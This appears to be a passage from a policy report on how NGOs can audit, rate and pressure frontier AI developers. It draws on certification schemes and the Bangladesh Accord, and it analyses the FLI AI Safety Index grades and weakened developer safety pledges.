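Most NGOs will never get on-site access to a frontier developer, but they can test its released products. A successful attack on a safeguard is strong evidence that it has a flaw, though a failed attack shows much less. An AAL-1 auditor can switch off the safety filters to see what the model would do without them, which outsiders usually cannot do. If the product refuses to help with a weapon, an outsider doesn't know whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter is blocking it.

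An NGO can also use public documents to establish that a company released a model without the safety report it had promised, that two of its documents contradict each other, or that a new version of a policy omits an earlier commitment. Public documents are less useful for proving that a company kept its promises, because an NGO can't confirm from them that the company ran its tests as described.

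Trends in ability are even harder to detect, because the strongest models may be used inside a company long before the public sees them. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had been steady apart from one jump, with Claude Mythos. The scores of internal models ruled out that reading. An NGO that tracks public benchmarks should expect to notice an acceleration late.

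Other organisations sometimes hold part of the evidence. Hugging Face published its own account of the July attack, including when it had cut the agents off, and METR could compare this with OpenAI's dates. Customers, suppliers and victims of an incident do not have to present the developer's version of events, and an NGO can ask them without the developer's permission. At Rana Plaza, anyone could have counted the floors from the street and asked the authorities how many the owner had permission to build.

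An NGO can also learn from the terms of audits it did not conduct. When a developer announces an outside assessment, the NGO can ask who chose the dates, what the assessors asked for but did not get, and who could remove text from the report. It can publish each developer's answers, or refusal to answer, in the same format. This needs no technical staff, and it would warn readers when an assessment covered only what was easy to check.

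The NGO has to word its own findings with the same care. It can prove that a company has published no result for a certain test, but it needs confirmation from an employee or an internal document to prove that the company never ran the test.

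## What happens when a firm fails

An auditor who finds a fault usually starts by issuing a corrective action request, which describes the fault and sets a deadline for fixing it. In FSC forest audits, the forest owner normally has a year to fix a minor fault and three months to fix a major one. If the forest owner misses the deadline, the certification body can suspend the certificate, and the owner can't sell wood as certified until the fault is fixed. If the certificate is withdrawn, the owner has to apply again. The organization that runs the scheme can also expel a company, and may then end its dealings with the company's whole corporate group.

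Outsiders can set off the same steps by complaining. A complaint may also lead to a remedy for the people the company harmed, such as compensation or a safer building.

Few figures exist on how often schemes do any of this. MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center found that 35 of the 45 initiatives they catalogued could penalise a member that broke the rules. Only 18 had a complaints process for people outside the membership. More than 60% of the initiatives that could penalise members did not publish audit results for individual members, so outsiders couldn't check whether they used that power.

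### Objections, probation and suspension

When a certification body decides that a fishery meets the MSC standard, groups that took part in the assessment can ask an independent adjudicator to review the decision before the certificate is issued. The adjudicator checks whether the certification body followed the procedure and scored the fishery reasonably, but does not reassess the fishery. A group that thinks the standard itself is too lax therefore has few grounds for objecting, and conservation groups have rarely stopped a certificate this way.

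FSC can cut ties with a company for serious offences, even those committed in forests it doesn't certify. In 2015, campaigners accused Schweighofer, an Austrian timber company, of buying illegally cut wood in Romania, and WWF complained to FSC. FSC's investigators recommended cutting ties, but in December 2016 its board put the company on probation instead. After protests from environmental groups, the board cut ties in February 2017.

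RSPO, the palm oil scheme, has a panel that can suspend members in response to complaints. In April 2016, RSPO suspended the certification of the Malaysian company IOI, one of its founding members, over forest clearing in Indonesian Borneo. Unilever and other large customers then stopped buying from IOI. The company sued RSPO but dropped the case within weeks, and RSPO lifted the suspension that August. The suspension hurt IOI quickly because its customers had promised to buy certified oil.

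### Why schemes hesitate to expel

Schemes that depend on membership fees have several reasons to avoid expelling a company. They would lose its fees, and perhaps those of suppliers that joined because of it. The company may move to a rival label. Expulsion also draws attention to the bad products that carried the scheme's label.

Schemes also have better reasons not to expel a firm. A scheme has no influence over a company it has expelled, and probation may lead to repairs that expulsion would not. If customers leave after an expulsion, workers who did nothing wrong can lose their jobs.

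But companies can predict this reluctance. Suppose repairs would cost a company $K$, expulsion would cost it $B$, and it thinks the scheme would carry out the expulsion with probability $e$. If it cares only about money, it makes the repairs when

$$eB > K$$

If a scheme never expels anyone, $e$ is zero, and its deadlines and warnings work only on companies that want to comply anyway. This fits MSI Integrity's conclusion that initiatives could do little for human rights once corporate goodwill broke down.

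### The Bangladesh Accord

Before the Rana Plaza building collapsed, unions and campaign groups had tried to get clothing brands to sign a binding safety agreement for Bangladesh. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *History Bangladesh Safety Accord*, Gap helped shape the text but announced in October 2012 that it would monitor its factories itself. The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) is dated 13 May 2013, 19 days after the collapse. Two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, initially signed it with 40 brands and retailers, and 220 companies had joined by July 2015.

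The contract worked as follows:

1. Each brand had to name its suppliers in Bangladesh and require them to accept inspections.
2. Brands and unions jointly appointed an independent chief inspector. They could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence.
3. The inspector sent each report to the factory, the brands and worker representatives within two weeks, and published it within six weeks, along with any repair plan.
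4. Brands had to require repairs by fixed deadlines and agree prices that made the repairs affordable. A factory that closed for repairs had to keep paying its workers for up to six months.
5. If a factory refused to take part, its brands had to warn it and finally stop buying from it.
6. If a union accused a brand of breaking the contract, a committee of three union representatives, three company representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization had 21 days to decide. Either side could then go to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the result.

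Brands also promised to keep up their orders with their main suppliers for the first two years, as long as this was commercially viable. Each brand paid for the inspections in proportion to how much clothing it made in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year.

The Accord could expel factories more easily than a certification scheme can expel its members because the factories did not sit on its governing committee or fund it, so losing one did not reduce its budget.

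Expulsion also cost a factory more because the brands acted together. *Five Years After Rana Plaza* (Barrett, Baumann-Pauly and Gu, 2018), a report from New York University's business school, gives the Accord's estimate that repairs cost roughly $250,000 per factory. Suppose a factory earns a profit of $300,000 a year from five brands that order equal amounts, and a brand that leaves stays away for 18 months, the minimum exclusion the Accord later adopted. If one brand leaves, the owner loses $90,000 and is better off skipping the repairs. If all five leave, the owner loses $450,000, so repairing pays if the chance of being expelled for not doing so is above 56%. With only three brands in the agreement, the loss is $270,000, and repairing pays only if that chance is above 93%.

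### Inspections, repairs and expulsions

Every factory had faults at its first inspection. Barrett and colleagues report that 97% of the Accord's factories lacked a safe way out in a fire, and 62% were at risk of structural damage in severe wind. Inspectors recorded 130,211 faults across 2,024 factories, or about 64 each.

By early 2018, factories had repaired 85% of the faults, according to the same report. The total in *Binding Power* (Anner 2018) works out to 74%, but it includes only repairs that inspectors had verified. Only 127 of 1,631 active factories had finished everything on their original list. Owners had quickly removed lockable gates, which is cheap, but most factories that needed a fire alarm system had not yet installed one that passed inspection.

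Progress on the expensive items stayed slow. The International Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2022), issued under the successor to the original agreement, reports that the initial repairs were 92% complete. But almost nine years after Rana Plaza, 564 of the 1,392 factories then covered by the agreement still had exits that inspectors had not fully approved.

The programme still exists. International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* page lists 248 brands and 1,766 factories as of September 2026. The RMG Sustainability Council now carries out the inspections. According to its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026), factories had corrected 81% of 156,325 recorded faults by the end of June. The council changed its method in January, so the 81% figure does not mean that repairs have gone backwards since 2022. Boilers, which inspectors added later, are far behind, at 13%.

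The brands did carry out the threat to stop buying. By March 2022, the International Accord had made 204 factories ineligible, about 9% of the 2,364 it had inspected or scheduled for inspection. Another 313 had left the programme because no member brand was responsible for them any more. The contract therefore lost influence over more factories because brands bought elsewhere than because it punished the owners.

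Workers and their representatives had also filed 4,453 complaints by March 2022. Of these, 1,753 concerned health and safety, and the inspectors had closed all but 130 of these, though not necessarily in the worker's favor. Forty complaints alleged reprisals for an earlier complaint. A factory that refused to resolve a safety complaint could face the same warnings and lose the same customers as one that refused to repair its wiring.

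The process for requesting money worked less well. Factories made 168 requests for help with repair costs, of which 74 were resolved and 45 were dismissed. Another 25 factories became ineligible before the Accord had settled their requests. The Accord had not referred any requests to the committee that could declare a brand in breach of its duty to make repairs affordable.

### Taking a brand to arbitration

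The unions IndustriALL and UNI used the arbitration clause twice, bringing cases against two fashion brands in July and October 2016 (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*, 2018). In September 2017 the tribunal ruled that it could hear the claims but kept the brands' names secret. Both brands settled before the main hearing, and the tribunal closed the cases in July 2018, after the brands had done what they had promised.

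According to IndustriALL, the unions had argued that one brand failed to make its suppliers fix hazards in time. The brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, and $300,000 into a fund that the unions run for workers in supply chains. The repair money was at most about $13,000 per factory, a twentieth of the average cost of repairs. But the unions could make a multinational company pay for failing to press its suppliers, even though none of those factories had collapsed.

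The unions' independence mattered here. A scheme that depended on this brand's fees would have had the usual reasons to settle for a warning.

### The company-led Alliance

Most American companies refused to join the Accord because they feared open-ended liability. Walmart, Gap and others founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead, which had no comparable liability clause and no unions on its board. Barrett and colleagues compared the two in early 2018:

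| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 220 | 29 |
| Factories inspected at the start | 2,022 | 836 |
| Factories still active | 1,631 | 666 |
| Faults repaired | 85% | 88% |
| Factories that had finished the original repairs | 127 | 330 |
| Factories cut off | 96 | 168 |

The Alliance did better on several of these measures. It had cut off about one in five of the factories it inspected, compared with one in 21 at the Accord. About half of its active factories had finished their repairs, though the Alliance counted "substantial completion", which may be a looser test. Brands evidently did not need a binding contract to drop an unsafe factory.

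These figures can't show how much the contract achieved, because the two groups of factories differed and both sets of brands faced heavy public pressure after Rana Plaza. A contract makes more difference when attention has faded and a brand would rather do nothing. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018), its factories had by then corrected 93% of faults, and it had cut off 178 factories. Its brands planned to hire a local company to continue monitoring, while the Accord's brands renewed their binding agreement.

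Bangladesh's government was responsible for most of the remaining exporters. It could threaten only to close a factory or cancel its export licence, and few people believed it would cancel hundreds of licences in an industry that earned 80% of the country's export revenue. By February 2018, 21 of the 754 factories it was following up had finished their repairs.

### Objections from factory owners and the government

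Factory owners complained that brands demanded expensive repairs while paying less for clothes. Barrett and colleagues report that the price of cotton trousers had fallen 13% since the collapse. Rubana Huq, who runs a large manufacturer, asked brands for 15 to 20 cents more per garment instead of guidelines. Relatively few owners took up the financial help on offer, and many preferred to borrow elsewhere or pay in cash.

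Some owners also thought the inspectors were arbitrary. The Accord cut off a supplier called Sidko in 2016. One of Sidko's owners said the family had already spent more than $100,000 on improvements and that the demands kept changing. Another company was stuck because its modern factory had glass walls, which the company considered fireproof, while the Accord insisted on brick.

Expulsion did not always protect workers either. An excluded factory could look for customers in Russia, elsewhere in Asia or at home. Thousands of subcontractors belonged to neither programme, and one subcontractor showed Barrett and colleagues complete plans for a fire safety system he had never installed.

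The government and the manufacturers' association objected to foreigners setting the rules. The association's president said the association had allowed the programmes to operate for five years and that they were now disturbing the industry. According to Fibre2Fashion's *Bangladesh high court stays new Accord agreement* (2017), a court froze the Accord's extension in October 2017 until the following May because the government had not approved it. A later order would have closed the Accord's Dhaka office in November 2018. According to Business Recorder's *Bangladesh factory safety monitors get court extension*, the Supreme Court let the Accord stay for another 281 working days after the Accord made a deal with the manufacturers.

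Under the deal, the RMG Sustainability Council took over the inspections in June 2020. Brands, unions and manufacturers each got six board seats, which gave manufacturers a third of the votes in the body that inspects their factories. One local union leader told reporters that this threatened workers' safety. The manufacturers' associations also took on a role in enforcement, as they are supposed to withdraw a document that an excluded factory needs to export clothes. This makes exclusion more severe, if the associations do it to their own members.

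The council could not legally force brands to stop buying. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh labour rights orgs express concern over voluntary RSC* records that the two union federations announced they would leave the council in June 2021 and called for a new binding agreement. The brands signed one that took effect that September. The council still does the inspections, but the unions can again take a brand to arbitration.

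### What an NGO can do after a bad finding

Suppose an NGO has audited a frontier AI developer and found that it released a model without running the safety tests it had promised. The developer disputes this, cancels the next visit and stops answering emails. The NGO has five main options.

The NGO can publish the finding without the developer's help, unless it has signed a contract that forbids publication or lets the developer remove text. Before the audit starts, the NGO should therefore negotiate the right to announce that the audit has ended and why. The Accord's chief inspector had a similar right to name factories that were slow to make repairs. Publication becomes less effective with time, because the developer can soon say that the finding concerns an old model.

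The NGO can withhold or withdraw a certificate. A developer that has walked away has already decided it can manage without one, so this hurts only if a customer, insurer or government requires the certificate. The NGO can at least treat refusal to cooperate as failure. Under the Accord, not cooperating with inspectors was enough to start the warnings. An AI certificate could lapse automatically if the developer refused access for, say, 30 days, which would also spare the NGO a difficult vote on whether to expel a paying client.

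An auditor can report a failing developer to a regulator, which may be able to demand documents or impose fines where an AI law provides for them. The developer cannot end that process by ignoring it. But a regulator with few staff may do nothing. The Bangladesh Accord sent its files on excluded factories to the government's inspection department, but the factories already under that department were making much slower progress on safety repairs. Confidentiality can also stop an auditor from reporting what it knows, so the audit contract needs to allow disclosure to regulators.

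An NGO can alert a developer's customers and insurers. Customers can refuse to renew contracts and insurers can raise premiums without access to the developer's offices. A bank that uses the developer's model can also ask for an explanation that the developer would deny to an NGO. However, the largest developers may be able to do without insurance, and a single customer matters little to them.

Finally, an NGO can support a lawsuit. It usually has no claim of its own, but it can give evidence to people the model has injured, or to customers and investors whom the developer misled about its tests. A court can order the developer to hand over documents, so a lawsuit is the strongest option against one that refuses to talk. Litigation is slow, though, and normally somebody must already have suffered a loss. The unions' arbitration took two years even though their contract gave them the right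 to bring it.

An NGO with a small budget should publish its finding first, because the other four options work better once a credible finding is public. Publishing is also the only option that doesn't need someone else to respond, although it may not change the developer's behaviour if nobody responds.

### Who could stop doing business with a developer?

The brands in Bangladesh had thousands of factories to choose from, so they lost little by dropping one. They were also required to act together. No group of companies in AI is in quite the same position.

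Cloud providers come closest in one respect. Many developers rent computers from them to train and run their models, so they could put pressure on a developer over systems that it never sells, such as the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But they can't cut off Google, which trains its models in its own data centres. Some providers have also invested in the developers they would need to punish. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. A provider that cut off its largest tenant would lose a great deal of money, so a threat to do so is hard to believe. It could more plausibly refuse to rent out more capacity until the developer accepted an audit.

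Large customers, such as banks, hospitals, software companies and government departments, have less to lose. Many can switch to another company's model, at some cost, if they have planned for it. But there are only a handful of frontier developers. If three of five refused an audit, keeping their word would leave customers dependent on the other two, and they would probably look for an excuse to break it. When a model is used only internally, customers can put pressure on the developer only by reducing the income that pays for it.

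A fairly small group of customers might still be enough to influence a developer. If a developer has sales of $20 billion a year and customers who account for 5% of that leave for a year, it loses $1 billion in revenue. A $1 million audit is cheap by comparison, even if the developer also worries about leaks. But if the audit recommends postponing a major release at a cost of $2 billion, the developer will accept the loss of these customers. So such a group could probably win access for auditors well before it could enforce their most expensive recommendations.

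The customers would have to commit before they knew which developer would fail. An agreement modelled on the Accord could require them to stop signing new contracts with any developer that refused an agreed audit, and later to stop renewing old ones. They would share the cost of the audits in proportion to their spending on AI. NGOs would also sign, and could take a customer to arbitration if it kept buying. Competition authorities may treat a joint refusal to buy as an illegal boycott, so the group would need legal advice, and perhaps official approval, before starting.

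Government departments are the most likely to join first because they already attach conditions to their purchases. Private customers have little reason to sign until something goes badly wrong, and Gap's refusal to sign in 2012 suggests that most won't. NGOs can still write the agreement and settle the audit terms in advance. When brands became willing to sign, the unions and campaigners in Bangladesh already had a text from 2012.

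## Public ratings given without the firm's consent

A developer that has shut out its auditor still can't withdraw from a public rating, which an NGO can compile mostly from public documents.

### From indicators to a grade

An NGO rates firms by first choosing indicators, which are questions it will ask about every firm, such as whether outsiders can test a model before release. It then gathers evidence, scores each firm on each indicator, decides how much each indicator counts, and publishes the result.

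Raters must decide how to score a firm when evidence is missing. If they treat silence as failure, a careful but secretive firm gets a bad mark it may not deserve. If they leave out indicators that lack evidence, firms learn that saying nothing is safer than admitting a weakness. Raters of AI developers mostly treat silence as failure, which encourages firms to disclose more but means the grade partly measures openness.

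The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose a rater marks two invented developers, Alder and Birch, from 0 to 4 on three indicators:

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | 4 | 2 |
| Whistleblower policy | 1 | 2 |
| Incident reporting | 1 | 3 |
| Average with equal weights | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| Average if testing counts for half | 2.50 | 2.25 |

With equal weights, Birch gets a C+ and Alder a C on the American scale, where a C is worth 2.0 and a C+ 2.3. If the rater gives testing as much weight as the other two indicators combined, the companies swap grades.

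### Whether a bad grade leads to improvement

*How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) studied several hundred American companies and the environmental ratings issued by KLD, an agency that scored companies for socially minded investors. KLD greatly expanded its coverage in the early 2000s, so many companies were first rated for reasons that had little to do with their own conduct. Chatterji and Toffel compared poorly rated companies with those rated better or not at all, using the toxic emissions that factories must report to the US government.

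The poorly rated companies later improved more than the others. The response was stronger among companies in heavily regulated industries, which had more to gain from looking clean, and among companies that still had cheap improvements available. Dirty companies have more pollution to cut whether or not anyone rates them, so the comparison with unrated companies matters. That comparison is imperfect because KLD rated the larger companies first.

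In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced a compulsory rating for restaurants, with health inspectors issuing letter grades on cards to display in the window. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose afterwards. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Inspectors might have become more generous once a bad grade could hurt a business, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital records and found that admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

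That last figure became famous, but the grades probably don't explain the drop. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) repeated the analysis with more data. It found that a very large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades began, and that illness later also fell in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

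Both studies compared the rating with something the rater didn't control, such as emissions or hospital admissions. Raters of AI developers rarely have such a measure. Without one, they can't tell whether a developer whose grade improves has become safer or has only written better documents. Hygiene inspectors also had access to the kitchens, so their grades were closer to an audit than to an NGO's rating.

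### Why raters disagree

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Correlations between pairs of agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's correlate at 0.99.

Agencies can disagree because they cover different topics (scope), use different evidence for the same topic (measurement), or give the topics different importance (weight). For example, one agency may judge how a company treats its workers by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. Weights can reverse a ranking, as they did for Alder and Birch, but Berg and colleagues attributed only 6% of the disagreement to weight, compared with 56% to measurement and 38% to scope.

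They also found that an agency with a good overall opinion of a company tended to rate it higher on particular topics. A panel that grades AI developers could make the same mistake. A reviewer impressed by what they have read about a company's safety research may be more forgiving about its lobbying. Assigning different reviewers to different topics would help a little.

Raters of AI developers could all agree and still be wrong, because catastrophes are too rare to test their ratings. Disagreement among raters is also harmful, because a developer can quote its most favorable rating and a manager who wants to improve gets conflicting advice.

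### Learning to perform for the score

*Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007) describes how American law schools changed after the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* began ranking them. Schools shifted scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high test scores. Some moved weaker applicants into part-time programmes, whose students were left out of the rankings, or gave their unemployed graduates temporary jobs to improve the employment figures.

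The rankings were also partly self-fulfilling. Part of a school's score came from a survey of academics and lawyers, many of whom knew little about most schools and could fall back on last year's ranking. Applicants also relied on the rankings, so a school that dropped a few places attracted weaker students and could drop further.

Rating AI developers creates the same temptations. The Future of Life Institute, on the web page for its AI Safety Index, lists ways for each company to improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of the advice is demanding, such as restoring a promise to pause, but a company will naturally start with the changes that raise its score most for the effort involved.

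The institute partly guards against this, at least for whistleblowing, by using separate indicators for whether a company publishes its whistleblower policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated employees who spoke up. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They found similar gaps between policy and record at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba, which a rating based only on published policies would have missed.

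### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute is funded by donations rather than fees from the companies it grades. The July 2026 edition of its ratings is the fourth, and the institute documents each step of the rating process in unusual detail.

1. The institute chose nine companies. It consulted a leaderboard on which users compare chatbots, considered who was still investing in the most capable models, and wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.
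2. It set 37 indicators in six domains, two of them new. The additions cover serious safety incidents and military use.
3. Its staff collected public evidence up to 3 June, including company documents, benchmark results and press reports. They also emailed the companies 35 questions, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.
4. Staff sorted the evidence by indicator into grading sheets. They added notes on Chinese, European and American state rules, so that reviewers could see what the law already required.
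5. Seven outside reviewers, all volunteers, gave letter grades for whole domains, not for single indicators. They chose their own weights, and not everyone graded every domain.
6. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains. It published the results and some of the reviewers' comments but kept individual grades confidential.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
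|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
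| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Existential safety covers a company's plans for keeping very capable AI under control. The institute states on its web page, in its two-page summary and in the full report that no company exceeds C- in this domain. This is true, but the best grade is D+, which Anthropic and OpenAI share in every table in the summary and the full report. One sentence in the full report also gives OpenAI a C+ overall, while the report's tables show a C.

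Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, but existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If a reviewer weighted indicators equally within a domain, each existential safety indicator would be worth about 4.2% of the overall score and each information sharing indicator about 1.7%. Readers can't calculate the real weights because reviewers weighted the indicators differently.

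The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, and that it left out how well companies protect their models from theft because they rarely disclose enough to compare. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) advises corporate buyers to treat the grades as a measure of how a vendor is governed, not as a certification of how safely a particular model performs.

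### How one reviewer can change a grade

If $n$ reviewers grade a domain and one of them changes a mark by $\Delta$, the domain average moves by $\Delta/n$. Because there are six domains, the overall score moves by

$$\frac{\Delta}{6n}$$

Suppose four reviewers give a company a B- (2.7) for governance and a fifth gives it a D (1.0). The average is 2.36, so the company gets a C+ even though four of the five gave it a higher grade. The median would be a B-. The fifth reviewer's grade lowers the company's overall score by about 0.06.

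One reviewer's grade in one domain can be enough to change a company's overall letter. The published scores fit a rule that gives a company the highest letter whose value its score reaches, and OpenAI's 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+. If one reviewer had raised OpenAI from C to B in a single domain, even one graded by all seven reviewers, its score would have risen by 0.024, which is about enough for a C+.

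In 2026, Anthropic was 0.04 points short of a B-. In the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), at least four reviewers graded every domain. If four did so in 2026, one reviewer grading Anthropic a full letter higher in one domain would have raised its score by 0.042. The most quoted result, that no company scored above a C+, could therefore have depended on one reviewer's grade in one domain.

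Because individual grades are confidential, readers also can't tell whether the reviewers agreed. An average of 2.0 can come from four Cs, or from two As and two Fs. The institute keeps the grades private so that reviewers can be candid, but it could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming anyone.

### Four editions compared

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
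|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Companies answering the survey | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
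| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

The six companies that appear in every edition averaged 1.25 in 2024, 1.57 and 1.74 in the two editions of 2025, and 1.63 in 2026. The early rise may partly reflect changes in the institute's method. The first edition included carbon offsets and data crawling, which the institute later dropped, and only four reviewers served on all four panels.

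Some score changes are hard to explain by changes in the companies. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled between July and December 2025, then fell by more than half by the following July. OpenAI's safety framework has not changed since April 2025, yet reviewers gave the company a C for safety frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 edition and a C+ in both later ones. Readers can therefore learn very little from a change of one grade step or a few hundredths of a point. A drop as large as xAI's most recent one is probably meaningful, particularly since reviewers cited its chatbot's generation of sexual images of real people, including minors.

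Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises companies that release their models' weights, since Mistral's customers can build in safety controls themselves. The complaint is partly fair, because one indicator measures how well a company stops customers from removing safeguards by further training, which is very difficult once anyone can download the model. But Mistral also failed on safety frameworks because it had not published one, which a company with downloadable models can do. Meta, which has released many such models, got a C- on safety frameworks.

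The panel's opinions are another possible source of bias. Axios points out that several reviewers, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, are prominent voices of concern about advanced AI. One indicator asks whether companies endorsed an October 2025 statement, listed among the institute's own projects, that calls for a halt to the development of superintelligence until it is safe. A company can reasonably object to losing marks for not endorsing its rater's statement. The effect is probably small, because this is one of ten indicators in one of six domains, but dropping the indicator would remove an easy argument for critics.

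### The Transparency Index and SaferAI's ratings

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index relies less on judgement. Its researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions about what a developer discloses, such as its training data or the computing power it used, and give one point for each yes. A reader who disputes a score can look up the question that caused it. But the index covers only disclosure, so a company could disclose everything about a dangerous model and score very well.

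| Edition | Developers | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 followed a change in procedure. For the first edition the researchers searched for public information themselves, but for the second they asked developers to submit reports, and many disclosed things they had never published. So engaging with companies can produce new disclosures, even when the rater doesn't need their consent. The later fall is harder to interpret, because the 2025 edition had new questions and added secretive companies such as xAI. That year xAI scored 14 and IBM scored 95. The researchers suggested that the large frontier developers, which scored in the middle, wanted to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but had little reason to aim for a high one.

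SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates only how companies manage risk, mainly by reading their safety frameworks. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. That month, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C for safety frameworks and the other three companies a D+.

The agreement between the two ratings is limited evidence that either is accurate, because the institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also shares its underlying evidence. The institute's reviewers do their own scoring, but in Berg and colleagues' terms, the ratings have nearly the same scope and much of the same measurement. An independent check would need different evidence, such as interviews with former employees. eWeek reports that UC Berkeley researchers published a separate assessment of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google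 and Meta in April 2026 and also found uneven practices.

Ratings also need frequent updates. When the institute published its summer 2026 edition, AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, had not been updated since September 2025. Between those dates, every leading developer released new models and several rewrote their safety frameworks.

### Developers weaken their pledges

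Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy set capability levels and the safeguards required at each. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026.

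The old promise was weaker than many people had assumed. It began with demanding safeguards, but a footnote let Anthropic lower them if competitors were not meeting similar standards. Under the new policy, Anthropic keeps the safeguards it already had but begins with less demanding ones for future models. It will add stronger ones if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry protect models against theft by foreign governments, which was previously one of its own commitments.

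Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results made a weak case for others to act. The political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve without government help. An executive also told *TIME*, as Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

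Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the change at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to have paused anyway, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. A firm that must stop at a threshold also has a reason to deny reaching it. In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes a report on its overall risk every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally. But Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and they worried that other companies would weaken their commitments too without becoming more open.

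Other companies had also been backing away from their commitments. The institute's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, that Meta had retreated from its own, and that OpenAI could adjust its requirements if competitors behaved differently. By June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind had expressed support for a coordinated pause. No company has promised to stop first, and the institute notes that these offers depend on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under verifiable terms.

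The grades barely reflect this. Between the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition and the next one, Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-, even though one reviewer said its retreat had undermined such frameworks across the industry. Reviewers gave Anthropic credit for detailed definitions, a named officer in charge and outside review of its compliance. These seem to have outweighed the lost pledge, since a well-organised policy can score highly while promising less. Over the same period, Meta's grade rose from D+ to C-, OpenAI's stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind's fell from C+ to C.

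A rater can avoid this by grading the strength of a company's promises separately from the quality of its procedures. It also has to keep up with revisions. The reviewers read version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy. Version 3.4, the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July, the month the institute published its grades.

### Signs of influence, and other explanations

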